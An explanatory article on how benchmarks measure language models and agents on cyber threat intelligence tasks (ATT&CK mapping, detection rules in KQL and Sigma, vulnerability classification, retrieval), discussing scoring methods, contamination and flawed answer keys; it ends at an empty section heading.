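# Measuring how well language-model agents understand and act on cyber threat intelligence

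## What is cyber threat intelligence, and what do analysts do with it?

Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is evidence-based information about who attacks computer systems, how they operate and what traces they leave. Security companies, government agencies and independent researchers publish much of it as written reports, often after investigating an intrusion. Defenders at other organizations read these reports to check whether the same attackers have reached their networks, and to set up alerts in case they try. This work takes skill and a lot of reading, and researchers now test how much of it language models can do.

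*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), published by the US standards agency NIST, uses "intelligence" only for information about attackers that somebody has analysed, interpreted or enriched until it can support a decision. A bare list of suspicious network addresses becomes intelligence once an analyst adds who used them, when, and for what.

### What a threat report contains

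The most concrete part of a report is its indicators, the technical traces that defenders can use to recognise an attack. An indicator may be the address of a server that attackers use to control infected machines, a domain name, the subject line of a malicious email or the hash of a malicious file. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from the whole content of a file, so it works as a fingerprint. Reports also describe the attackers' behaviour, including how they got in, which tools they brought and what they did next. Many reports also offer an attribution, a judgement about who was responsible.

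In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a famous threat intelligence report on a group it called APT1. Its findings suggested that the group was a unit of the Chinese army, and most of the public argument was about that. The appendices listed many of the group's domain names and described the traces left by more than forty of its tools. In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) the security analyst David Bianco complained that defenders talked a lot about the domain names and hardly at all about the tools, which he thought mattered more.

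He reasoned from how much work an attacker must do to get around each kind of alarm. Changing a single bit of a file gives it a new hash, so an attacker can evade an alarm on a hash with almost no effort. Switching to a new network address is nearly as easy. A new domain name has to be registered and paid for, and may take a day or two to become visible across the internet. If defenders recognise an odd detail in the way a tool identifies itself to web servers, the attacker has to find that detail and change it. If they can recognise the tool however the attacker alters it, the attacker must find or build another and learn to use it. Behaviour is at the top of the pyramid, because an attacker whose habits set off the alarm has to learn new ones.

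Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary said in the abstract of a talk for MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, a practitioners' conference, that attackers have relied largely on the same small set of techniques for years. That is one practitioner's judgement, but it fits Bianco's account of how hard it is for attackers to change their techniques.

Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023) note in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* that indicators that are harder for an attacker to change tend to be less precise. For example, a matching hash almost certainly means that the malicious file is present, but a scheduled job may have been created by an intruder or by an administrator setting up a backup.

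Analysts need context to act on even a simple indicator. A domain in a report may belong to the attackers or to a legitimate company whose website they hacked, or the report may mention it only in passing. *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph*, by the research team at the security vendor SentinelOne, explains that a defender can block the attackers' own domain outright, but a hacked legitimate site needs a narrower response, such as a filter on particular pages. Software has long been able to extract addresses and hashes from text because they follow fixed formats. The judgements about what they mean are in the surrounding prose, and analysts extract these slowly and inconsistently by hand, so language models looked promising for this task.

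### ATT&CK, a catalogue of behaviour

Two authors may describe the same behaviour in different words, so analysts translate what they read into a common catalogue. The usual one is ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE began in 2013, at first to document attacks on companies' Windows networks. Its broadest category is the tactic, which MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* page defines as the "why" of an action, such as the attacker's goal of getting in or staying in. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique. The part of the catalogue that covers company networks holds 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October.

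Each technique has an identifier, such as T1053 for the abuse of task scheduling. Every major operating system can run a program at a set time, and according to MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2017) entry, attackers use this to start malicious code, once or repeatedly. One tactic it serves is persistence, which means keeping a foothold in a system. The sub-technique T1053.002 covers one scheduling program, "at". MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019) entry for it lists further uses, such as gaining higher privileges on a Linux machine whose settings allow "at" to run as the superuser.

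The catalogue also changes. In April 2026, MITRE split one of its tactics, Defense Evasion, into two (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), so an answer that was right in March could be out of date in May. Researchers also dispute which label fits a given sentence.

### From a report to a working rule

Suppose a report describes intruders on Linux machines who pipe shell commands to the scheduler, `at`. The example comes from *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can write detections. In a Linux shell, the vertical bar, or pipe, passes the output of one program to the next. The line `echo 'command' | at now + 3 minutes` therefore passes a command to `at`, which runs it three minutes later, when the intruder may already have logged out.

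The analyst first maps the behaviour to T1053 in ATT&CK or, more exactly, to T1053.002. This is quick and makes the rest of the work easier, because other analysts have filed known examples and older rules under the same number.

The analyst next works out where such behaviour would show up. Defenders record what happens on their computers, networks and cloud services, and call these records telemetry. A data source is the log or table where a given behaviour leaves traces. (MITRE retired its list of data sources in October 2025, but analysts still have to choose a data source.) For "at", the obvious choice is the table of process events, which has a row for each program that starts, with the time, machine, user and full command line. In Microsoft's products, this table is called DeviceProcessEvents.

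To search it, the analyst writes a query in Kusto Query Language (KQL), the language of Microsoft's security products. This one uses a condition from a query that a model wrote in Chakraborty and colleagues' test:

```
DeviceProcessEvents
| where ProcessCommandLine matches regex
    @"\|\s*at\s+(now|noon|midnight|\d{1,2}:\d{2})"
| project Timestamp, DeviceName, AccountName, ProcessCommandLine
```

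The first line names the table. The "where" clause keeps only the rows whose command line contains a pipe, then "at", then a time such as "now" or "14:30". The last line selects the columns to display.

The analyst then tests the query, ideally on logs that contain a known attack among ordinary activity. Security teams stage such attacks on isolated machines, and free collections of small scripted attacks exist for this purpose. Testing soon reveals gaps in the query. The scheduler also accepts the word "teatime", meaning four in the afternoon, which the query above would miss. An intruder can also put the commands in a file and pass that to "at" without a pipe. An analyst who has read the report but not looked at the data may not know that the shell sets up the pipe before it starts "at", so the row for "at" itself normally contains only `at now + 3 minutes`. The vertical bar appears in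 the row of a shell that received the whole line as its instruction, and a line typed into an open shell may leave no row with a pipe in it.

When the query finds what it should and stays quiet otherwise, the analyst turns it into a detection rule, a condition that runs over new telemetry and raises an alarm. Companies use different products with different query languages, so analysts often share rules in Sigma, a vendor-neutral text format that software can translate into those languages. The same condition looks like this in Sigma:

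```
title: Shell Command Piped to At
status: experimental
tags:
    - attack.persistence
    - attack.t1053.002
logsource:
    product: linux
    category: process_creation
detection:
    selection:
        CommandLine|re: '\|\s*at\s+(now|noon|midnight|\d{1,2}:\d{2})'
    condition: selection
level: medium
```

In a Sigma rule, the "logsource" section names the kind of telemetry, "detection" holds the condition, and the tags link the rule to ATT&CK. Analysts have to judge how broad to make the condition. *Scheduled Task/Job At* (Günal, 2020) is a Sigma rule that matches any use of "at" on Linux, so it catches a job scheduled for "teatime" but also fires whenever an administrator uses "at" to schedule a job. MITRE suggests a more demanding detection that needs a second data source. It looks for the use of "at", then for the job running and for changes to the files where Linux stores the jobs.

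### Agents, and what there is to measure

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop, where it reasons about what to do next, calls a tool and reads the result until it can give a final answer. Researchers call this pattern ReAct, from "reasoning" and "acting". The tools for threat intelligence might be a search over reports, a list of the available tables and a program that runs queries.

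Chakraborty and colleagues show one such run, in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 worked through the "at" task in much the same order as an analyst would have. The agent first searched the techniques and the tables, and chose T1053. The first reports it opened were about a different Linux scheduler, so it searched again and found one on "at". It looked up the column names and ran a broad query, then narrowed it over several rounds as it saw what the command lines looked like. After 11 steps it submitted a KQL query and a Sigma rule.

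Such a task combines several abilities that a test can also measure separately. Knowing a fact means, for example, saying what T1053 stands for without consulting any documents. Understanding a report means recognising T1053 in a paragraph that never uses the number, or telling the attackers' domain from a victim's. Acting on the report means producing something that works on real data. Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* announcement justifies the benchmark by the difference between acting on intelligence and recalling facts, under the slogan "Operationalization, not recall". The abilities are worth separating because a model that has memorised the whole catalogue can still write a query for a column that does not exist, and a model that has forgotten an identifier can quickly look it up if it has the tool.

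### How tests keep score

For queries and rules, the basic measures are precision and recall. Say the logs contain 8 rows that belong to the attack, and a query returns 10 rows, of which 6 are among those 8. Precision is the share of returned rows that are right, here 6 out of 10, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the attack's rows that the query found, 6 out of 8, or 0.75. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean:

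F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of the two figures. A query that returned all 1,000 rows of a log would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.008. Their ordinary average is about 0.50, but the F1 score is below 0.02. Claude's final query in the "at" run got an F1 of 0.35. One of its conditions matched every execution of "at", with or without a pipe, which may explain part of the low score.

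When the answer is a set of labels, testers often use Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. The answer key for the "at" task lists one technique, T1053. A model that answers with both T1053 and T1053.002 scores 0.5, because only one of the two labels is in the key. A model that gives only T1053.002, the more exact label, scores 0 if the scorer compares the identifiers literally. Extra checking can also lower the score. The key lists only the process table as a data source, so an agent that also checks the file table, as MITRE's advice on "at" would suggest, scores 0.5 instead of 1.

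Some qualities are hard to count, such as whether a Sigma rule is specific enough for daily use. To assess them, testers use a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. The judge in CTI-REALM, OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, scores a Sigma rule on syntax and specificity, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. A rule with perfect syntax and a specificity of 0.75 therefore gets 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.81. Claude's rule for "at" got 0.61. The rule matched only rows where the program was "at" and the command line contained one of a few fragments, such as a pipe. Because of how the shell handles pipes, it might well miss the command in the task, and a judge that reads the rule without running it is unlikely to detect this.

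A separate score for each step helps security teams more than a single total does, because they have to decide which steps to hand to an agent and where a person must still check the result. Model developers want to know which step fails, and Chakraborty and colleagues also meant their intermediate scores to serve as training rewards. Public evaluators need tests they can run themselves on any new model. The UK government maintains an open collection of such tests, and Microsoft said it would add CTI-REALM to it. An outside rerun would be useful because Microsoft both wrote the test and sells the security products whose logs and query language the test depends on.

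## What do question-and-answer tests of threat intelligence measure?

The simplest way to test a model on threat intelligence is to ask it questions with known answers. The tester needs no logs or tools, and a script can mark thousands of replies in minutes. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) is an early set of such questions. Its original results cover GPT-4 and other models that are now long out of date, but researchers still run newer models on its tasks and have copied most of those tasks into later benchmarks.

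### Five kinds of question

More than half of CTIBench consists of four-option multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o wrote most of them from web pages, mainly entries in ATT&CK and in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software vulnerable. Annotators then checked about 3,000 questions against the source pages. They corrected wrong answers and removed questions that had more than one correct option or could not be answered from the page. Alam and colleagues report a final count of 2,500, but their breakdown by source adds up to 2,400.

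The second task, root-cause mapping, uses 1,000 vulnerabilities from 2024, taken from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The model reads a description of each flaw and names the matching entry in CWE, which had more than 900 entries at the time. It gets no credit for a closely related entry. For example, if an attacker can trick a program's XML parser into fetching private files, the correct answer is CWE-611.

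For the severity task, the model reads another 1,000 descriptions and makes eight judgements about each flaw, such as whether the attacker must already be on the machine and whether the flaw exposes data. Software then uses a formula to turn those judgements into a severity score from 0 to 10. The test reports the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between these scores and the official ones, so lower is better.

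Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench* page shows individual questions with the answers of five models, and one of its severity items shows that a wrong answer can score perfectly on this measure. The item describes a flaw that lets an attacker with high privileges on a device crash it. The answer key therefore rates the effect on confidentiality and integrity as none and the effect on availability as high, which gives a severity of 4.4. Llama 3 70B rated the effect on integrity as high too, which gives 6.0, a deviation of 1.6. GPT-3.5 rated the effect on integrity as high and the effect on availability as none. That answer confuses a crash with tampering with data, but the formula weights the two effects equally, so the severity is also 4.4 and the deviation is zero.

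The fourth task is to extract ATT&CK techniques from 60 descriptions of malware. Alam and colleagues give the example of Janicab, a program for Apple computers that sent audio recordings and screenshots to the attackers' server. It used a valid developer certificate to look legitimate and a scheduled job to stay on the machine. The answer key lists four techniques: audio capture, screen capture, the abuse of trust controls and T1053, the scheduling technique. The description partly supports a fifth, T1041, which covers sending stolen data over the channel that controls the malware. If a model listed T1041 along with the other four, its precision on this description would fall to 0.8 and its F1 score to 0.89. The benchmark pools the correct, surplus and missing labels from all 60 descriptions before it calculates F1, a method called micro-F1.

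The last task is attribution. It uses 50 public reports on known hacking groups, with the names of the groups and their campaigns replaced by placeholders. An answer is correct if it gives the group's name or an alias. A second, more lenient score also accepts plausible answers. For instance, GPT-4 named APT35 for a report on MuddyWater and got credit because both groups are Iranian and behave similarly. The scoring program looks for a chain of aliases and related groups, of any length, linking the answer to the correct group, so the lenient score may accept quite distant groups.

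GPT-4 got 71% of the multiple-choice questions and 72% of the root causes right. It scored 0.64 on techniques and named 52% of the groups correctly, or 86% when plausible answers were counted. Gemini 1.5 rated severity most accurately, with an average error of 1.09 points. When the team told the models to reason before answering the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 gained less than one point and Llama 3 8B lost more than five. The team suspected that these questions mostly test memory.

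### Newer questions and a harder task

A fixed set of questions becomes less reliable over time, because attackers and catalogues change and new models may have trained on the published answers. *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025), a successor benchmark, therefore collects its material from live sources. Its software can download vulnerability records from the NVD for any period, and the team used January to July 2025. The software removes duplicate and very short descriptions and, for questions about root causes, keeps only vulnerabilities with exactly one CWE label. The benchmark has 8,100 items, and the team published a sample of 10% to 50% of the items for each task.

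The new task is to recommend defences. GPT-5 turned descriptions of ATT&CK techniques into short attack scenarios, and the model under test has to name the mitigations that ATT&CK links to each technique. In one scenario, an intruder on a Windows machine uses the `at` command to schedule a program for 03:00. The correct answers are M1018 (managing user accounts), M1026 (managing privileged accounts), M1028 (configuring the operating system) and M1047 (auditing). The technique is easy to recognise because the scenario names the command, but it is much harder to recall which mitigations MITRE linked to it.

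The team tested twelve models. GPT-5 had the highest average, 66.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 63.6%. The table shows their scores beside the best score of any open-weight model on each task.

| Task | Items | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, five options (accuracy) | 3,000 | 92.0 | 89.1 | 81.4 |
| Technique from a scenario (accuracy) | 500 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 33.8 |
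| Root cause (accuracy) | 2,000 | 71.6 | 71.2 | 60.0 |
| Severity (rescaled error) | 2,000 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 82.6 |
| Mitigations (F1) | 500 | 32.6 | 28.4 | 11.1 |
| Attribution (accuracy) | 100 | 39.0 | 31.0 | 26.0 |

The severity scores look better than they are. AthenaBench converts the average error into a percentage:

score = 1 − mean absolute deviation / 7.7

The 7.7 is the difference between the highest and lowest severity scores in the data, 10 and 2.3. GPT-5's 85.4% therefore means an average error of about 1.1 points, close to Gemini 1.5's on CTIBench's older vulnerabilities. A program that answered 6.2 every time would never be off by more than 3.9 points, so it would score at least 49% without reading anything.

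Progress on root causes has also been slow. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored about 71% on AthenaBench, roughly what GPT-4 had scored on CTIBench. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports 75.3% on CTIBench's version for a small security model from Cisco, more than any other model in its comparison, including the GPT-5 family. Models of such different ages and sizes score so similarly that part of the limit is probably in the questions. In one of Stanford's items, remote users can get into a SonicWall product "using existing SSH key". The official label is CWE-1188, an insecure default setting. Two of the five models chose CWE-798, hard-coded credentials, and the short description gives little basis for choosing between them.

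Mitigations were the hardest task, partly because the prompt requires exactly four identifiers, while the answer key for some scenarios has only one. In those scenarios, a model that follows this instruction and includes the right identifier has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25, so its F1 score cannot exceed 0.4. GPT-5 scored 51.9 with web search and 32.6 without it, which suggests that it often lacked a fact that an analyst would look up. *CTIBench* had tested models only without documents or tools, a limitation that *CTIConnect* (2025) points out.

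Training on the catalogue has a similar effect. In *Minerva*, Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 32,000 examples of how the public catalogues connect vulnerabilities, rules, techniques and mitigations. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on AthenaBench's mitigation task from 6.7 to 42.1, well above GPT-5's score without search. The trained model also beat GPT-5 on the severity task, with 87.6%. It probably improved by learning which labels the catalogues' maintainers tend to assign, rather than by becoming a better security adviser than GPT-5. Much of the score on both tasks depends on knowing those labels. The same training made a smaller model, Qwen3 4B, slightly worse at mitigations.

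The tasks differ in difficulty, but they mostly separate strong models from weak ones in the same way. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on 23 tasks from eight security benchmarks, including CTIBench and AthenaBench. A single factor explained 95% of the variation in the scores. The models ranged from 8 billion parameters to GPT-5.4, so general ability was bound to matter a lot, and a comparison of frontier models alone might show more specialised strengths. Still, the result gives little support for treating each task as a measure of a separate skill.

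### Questions about whole reports

Most items in these two benchmarks are a few lines long, while analysts read reports of many pages. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, has 588 questions about 45 real reports from CrowdStrike and US government agencies. The model being tested receives every page of a report as an image. Meta's Llama models drafted most of the questions, some from a list of security topics and others from chains of facts, such as a group using malware that exploits a certain flaw. Security experts then checked every question and answer. To get questions that require some reasoning, the team told the model that screened the topic-based drafts to reject any whose answer was stated directly in the report.

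Each question has up to six options, and several can be right. The main score counts an answer as correct only if it includes all the right options and no others. A second score, the Jaccard similarity, gives partial credit. If A and C are right and the model picks A, C and D, it gets 0 on the first score and 2/3 on the second.

Guessing can earn a much higher Jaccard score than exact score. Most questions have one or two right options. Assuming every question has six options, a model that selected all of them would get fewer than 1% of the questions exactly right but would have an average Jaccard score of about 0.32. Deason and colleagues give an exact score of 1.7% to 2.9% for random guessing, depending on the strategy. Always picking one option at random would do better, at about 5.7%, because 201 of the 588 questions have a single right answer, but they did not include that strategy.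 All of these figures are far below what the models achieved.

The models got between 43% and 53% of the questions exactly right from the page images, and 5 to 10 percentage points more when they received the text instead. A few questions do need the pictures. The answer to one depends on the report's screenshot of a tweet with malicious QR codes. All six models in that comparison answered it correctly from the images, but only OpenAI's o3 did so from the text.

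Deason and colleagues were surprised that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had no large advantage on CyberSOCEval. Such models had brought a sudden jump in mathematics and coding. The team suggests that developers had not trained them to reason about security. That may be right, but the models also differed in size, age and general quality, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Two Cisco models of the same size allow a closer comparison. The reasoning version got 69.1% on CTIBench's multiple-choice questions, a modest gain over the 65.0% of an earlier version tuned to follow instructions. On AthenaBench's technique task, the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-4o by more than 24 points, but they are also newer. The small advantage on CyberSOCEval may have as much to do with its questions as with the subject.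 A model that thinks longer may find an extra option that it can defend, and under exact scoring an answer with one extra option gets no credit.

CyberSOCEval also has 609 questions about the logs that malware leaves when it runs in a sealed test environment. Scores in the first version ranged from about 15% to 28%, according to Cybersecurity News' *CyberSOCEval* article. Microsoft researchers then found a bug in the benchmark's code, and scores in the corrected version range from 23% to 34%.

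All of these results predate GPT-5 and Claude 4, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Later scores may not be comparable with them. In *Minerva*, an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B scores 64.8% on the threat-report questions, higher than the best frontier model scored from page images in 2025. A small, older model is unlikely to understand the reports better, so the higher score probably comes from a difference in how the reports were presented or the answers scored.

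### Memory, guesswork and faulty questions

A model trained on ATT&CK has learned facts that these tests are meant to cover. If its training data also included the test questions and answers, which researchers call contamination, it can score well without understanding the material. One way to check for contamination is to compare a model's scores on material from before and after its training data ends. Alam and colleagues did this for CTIBench's root-cause questions by adding vulnerabilities from 2021. Four of the five models scored slightly lower on these older vulnerabilities, the opposite of what memorised answers would produce.

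On attribution, GPT-4 identified the group in 18 of 31 reports (58%) from before its cutoff and 8 of 19 (42%) from after it. With so few reports, the gap could easily be chance, though the team concluded that memory helped to some extent.

The attribution tests in CTIBench and AthenaBench also rank models differently. When Berriche and colleagues ran their ten models on both, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of only 0.24, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They put this largely down to the benchmarks' different scoring rules for aliases and related groups. Contamination may also play a part, since CTIBench's reports and answers have been public since 2024, but the rankings alone are not enough to separate the two causes.

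Anonymising the reports does not remove all the clues to a group's identity. One AthenaBench item about APT41 leaves out the group's name but keeps the names of three malware families and several web addresses. Anyone who remembers the original reports can answer from the malware names without analysing the group's behaviour.

Refreshing a benchmark works best for vulnerabilities, because a flaw discovered last month really is new. It works less well for techniques, because AthenaBench selects those that MITRE created or modified after the start of 2024, and a small edit to an old entry is enough. The `at` technique, for example, has been in the catalogue since 2019, so models have had plenty of time to learn it. The vulnerabilities from 2025 will also end up in the training data of later models. The team can replace them, but scores from different years will then be based on different questions.

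Guessing raises scores most in the multiple-choice tests. With four options, a model that knows 61% of the answers and guesses the rest blindly will score about 71%, which is what GPT-4 scored. The wording of a question can also make the answer easier to guess. One AthenaBench question describes malware that tampers with a Windows service called ComSysApp and asks how to contain it. Of the five options, only the correct one mentions ComSysApp.

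AthenaBench's method of checking its multiple-choice questions may also have favoured two of the models. GPT-5 wrote the questions, then GPT-5 and a Gemini Pro model tried to answer them, and people reviewed only those that at least one of the two got wrong. The reviewers removed 279 questions and corrected the options of 126 others. They did not see questions where both models agreed with a wrong key. The procedure also removed some questions that GPT-5 or Gemini had failed, but it did not screen questions against the other models. AthenaBench acknowledges that GPT-5's part in writing the data may give it a modest advantage.

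Some of the questions that no model could answer are poor questions. One CTIBench item on Stanford's page asks for the technique number of "System Information Discovery" and offers T1425, T1426, T1427 and T1428. The answer key gives T1426, which is correct in ATT&CK's matrix for mobile devices. In the much more widely used matrix for company networks, the technique with that name is T1082, which is not an option. The team had told GPT-4o to specify the matrix where necessary, but this question mentions only ATT&CK. All five models got it wrong. Three chose T1425, one chose T1427 and one chose T1428. An expert could work out that the question must be about mobile devices, since none of the options fits the other matrix. A model that knew only the more common number would have had to guess, though an analyst could look up the distinction in a few seconds.

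In another item that all five models missed, the answer key looks wrong. The question is which of four tools can use PowerShell, a Windows scripting language, to discover email accounts. The key is Magic Hound, a hacking group rather than a tool. Another option is MailSniper, a PowerShell tool that can retrieve the address list of a company's mail server. GPT-4o probably took the answer from a sentence about Magic Hound on the ATT&CK page and did not account for MailSniper, which fits the question better.

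All five models missed 293 of the multiple-choice questions, but that doesn't show that most of them are faulty. To find wrong answer keys, Berriche and colleagues collected questions from several benchmarks on which most models disagreed with the official answer. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of these questions. It judged the key wrong in 238 (24%) and found no error in 653. Because these were the most suspicious questions, the share of wrong keys in the full benchmarks is probably much lower. Still, a few faulty questions can change the order of two models that are only a point or two apart.

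## How much does it help to let a model look things up?

Analysts rarely work from memory, because they can search catalogues and old reports. Developers give models similar help through retrieval, in which software finds passages that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval suits threat intelligence because researchers disclose new vulnerabilities every day, so a model's knowledge starts to go out of date as soon as its training ends, and because many of the facts are in free-text reports from dozens of publishers. When Chakraborty and colleagues took away agents' access to such reports, the scores of all five models they tested fell, by 0.077 to 0.150 on a scale from 0 to 1.

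The usual search compares meanings rather than exact words. An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the question. The software then calculates the cosine similarity between the question's list, q, and each passage's list, p:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The model receives the few highest-scoring passages, often five.

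### One benchmark under two names

*CTIArena* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models both closed-book and with reference material. In the closed-book test the models saw only the question, as in Alam and colleagues' CTIBench. In August 2026 the same five researchers published *CTIConnect* at KDD, a data-mining conference. It is a renamed version of CTIArena with 1,860 questions instead of 691. Its main comparison of the ten models still uses 691 questions, and its scores on questions about reports match CTIArena's to two decimal places. CTIConnect adds new analyses and new results on catalogues, but it does not independently confirm the older results.

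Some questions ask for links between CWE, ATT&CK, the CVE list (which numbers publicly known vulnerabilities) and CAPEC (which describes attack patterns). The team took the answers from the official links between these catalogues. Other questions quote a passage from a report and ask for the matching ATT&CK technique or CWE weakness. For these, two annotators matched passages to entries and a third settled disagreements.

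The remaining questions require several reports, for example to profile an attacker or trace how a malware family changed. The team collected 321 reports from 35 publishers and grouped those about the same attacker, malware or campaign. Each question included the newest report from a group, and the model being tested had to find the older ones. In all three cases, a language model wrote the questions and answers from the matched material, a model judge discarded weak ones, and practitioners checked the rest.

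CTIConnect compares the plain retrieval described above with a method tailored to each kind of question. For catalogue links, the model rewrites the question in the catalogue's vocabulary before the search. For passages, it splits the text into separate behaviours and searches for each one. For sets of reports, the software merges aliases, then looks for shared names of attackers, malware and vulnerabilities. The table shows the ten models' average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

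| Kind of question | Closed-book | Plain retrieval | Tailored retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking two catalogues | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Labelling a passage | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Combining several reports | not tested | 0.48 | 0.55 |

### When finding the record is the whole task

One CTIArena question asks which weakness corresponds to CVE-2023-38327. The answer is CWE-203, "observable discrepancy", because the vulnerable software responds differently to valid and invalid usernames, which lets an attacker work out which accounts exist. In the closed-book condition, the model is given only the CVE number and must recall one record among more than 200,000. GPT-5 got only 9% of such questions right. GPT-5 did far better on AthenaBench, where the prompt describes the flaw. The low closed-book score therefore shows that models have not memorised the CVE records, and is a poor measure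 of whether they can recognise a weakness.

In the other condition, CTIArena's software finds the CVE number in the question and adds the official record to the prompt. The prompt template in Cheng and colleagues' appendix has one field for the vulnerability's description and another for related weaknesses. If the second field contains CWE-203, the model only has to copy it. Llama 3 8B, a small model, went from 1% to 89% on these questions. The difficulty was in finding the record, which an ordinary database query would have done without a language model.

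CTIConnect makes the search harder because the model has to connect a description with a category. In its example, a software library reveals valid usernames through differences in response time. The tailored method rewrites this as "observable discrepancy" and finds CWE-203. But CWE also has a more specific entry for timing differences, CWE-208, and a model that chose it would get no credit. CTIConnect's sample records also contain the official links, so if the search covers those fields, some of the near-perfect scores still come from copying.

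The reverse task, naming a vulnerability that has a given weakness, is even less suitable as a closed-book test. CWE has about 900 entries, so the average weakness has more than 200 known vulnerabilities. The answer key for CWE-192, an integer coercion error, lists only one, CVE-2022-2639. A model that named a different correct example would score zero.

### When the passage misleads, or the model ignores it

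Labelling a passage takes more judgement. One question quotes a report saying that the operators of Cuba ransomware "were infiltrating networks by encrypting files" with the extension ".cuba". The correct technique is T1486, "Data Encrypted for Impact". A closed-book model can often recognise the behaviour and recall the number. A plain search on the whole sentence might return entries about breaking into networks, because of the word "infiltrating". The tailored method searches separately for "file encryption", "business disruption" and "ransom extortion", which leads to T1486 and leaves the model little reasoning to do once that entry is in the prompt.

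Plain retrieval sometimes made models less accurate. On one of the two passage tasks, GPT-5 answered 99 of 120 questions correctly from memory, 89 with plain retrieval and 108 with the tailored method. Cheng and colleagues traced some errors to passages that resembled the question but concerned a different problem. In one case the weakness was single-factor authentication (CWE-308), but the search returned text about password policies. Some models then chose weak password requirements (CWE-521) or unlimited login attempts (CWE-307).

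In other cases, the search found the right evidence but the model still answered incorrectly. Llama 3 8B had the correct description of CWE-521 in its prompt and named an unrelated weakness. Ignoring correct evidence accounted for 15% of the errors on weaknesses. In CTIConnect's analysis of 100 selected questions, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 89% correctly when the search had found the right evidence, compared with 61% for two small models. When the search had failed, GPT-5 got 42% right from memory, and Llama 3 8B got 18%.

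In CTIConnect's results on passages, the tailored search found the right entry 89% of the time, but GPT-4o's F1 score was only 0.66. With that search, using the evidence was a bigger problem for GPT-4o than finding it.

GPT-5's jump from 89 to 108 correct answers may not be due to better search alone. Only the tailored method's instructions explicitly allowed the model to use its own knowledge if it had a better answer. On average across the models, the tailored search found the right entry for only 43% of the questions in one passage task and 62% in the other. GPT-5 scored 90% and 76% on those tasks, so it probably answered many questions from memory.

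It is also unclear which task GPT-5's 90% belongs to. The text of both papers assigns it to ATT&CK techniques, but CTIArena's tables contradict each other. Every score in the same column as the 90% is a multiple of 1/120, and CTIArena had 120 passage questions about weaknesses. Every score for the other passage task is a multiple of 1/50, and there were 50 passage questions about techniques. The 90% therefore probably belongs to weaknesses. If so, weaknesses are easier to label than techniques, the opposite of what the papers conclude.

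Most search systems also ignore the structure of the ATT&CK catalogue, which groups techniques under tactics. *Hierarchical Retrieval Augmented Generation for Adversarial Technique Annotation in Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) criticises a leading system for searching more than 200 techniques as a flat list when it could use the tactics to narrow the search.

### When the answer is spread over several reports

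Security companies give the same attackers different names, so a search for APT29 can miss a report that calls the group Cozy Bear. Advertising and menus on web pages add noise. CTIConnect gives the example of Magniber, a ransomware family. Given a report from 2023, the tailored search found earlier ones from 2017 and 2021 that plain retrieval missed. Together, the three reports showed six years of activity.

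Better search has raised scores on such questions only slightly. With GPT-4o, the tailored method increased the share of searches that found the right reports from 73% to 76%, and the answer score from 0.53 to 0.57. CTIConnect concludes that search is the bottleneck, while the earlier CTIArena attributes the problem to the difficulty of combining evidence, even after the right reports are found. The GPT-4o figures fit CTIArena's explanation better, since the model had the right reports about three-quarters of the time but its answer score was well below that.

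The answer keys may also lower the scores. One question asks for all the variants of the BlackCat malware, and its key includes ExMatter, a tool for stealing data, and COBEACON, a name for Cobalt Strike, which many unrelated attackers use. A careful analyst might leave out both. A model grades the answers, and CTIConnect reports strong agreement between GPT-4 and three experts on 115 individual claims (Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But CTIArena names GPT-5 as the judge for the same scores, so one description is probably wrong.

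CTIConnect also tried a general method in which the model reasons about what it has found and searches again, up to three times, which is closer to what an agent does. For catalogue links, repeated search closed 18% of the gap between plain and tailored retrieval, consistent with the paper's claim that such methods close only a small fraction of it. But it closed about half of the much smaller gaps for passages and sets of reports, so developers may not need a special method for every kind of question.

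### A test based on analysts' daily work

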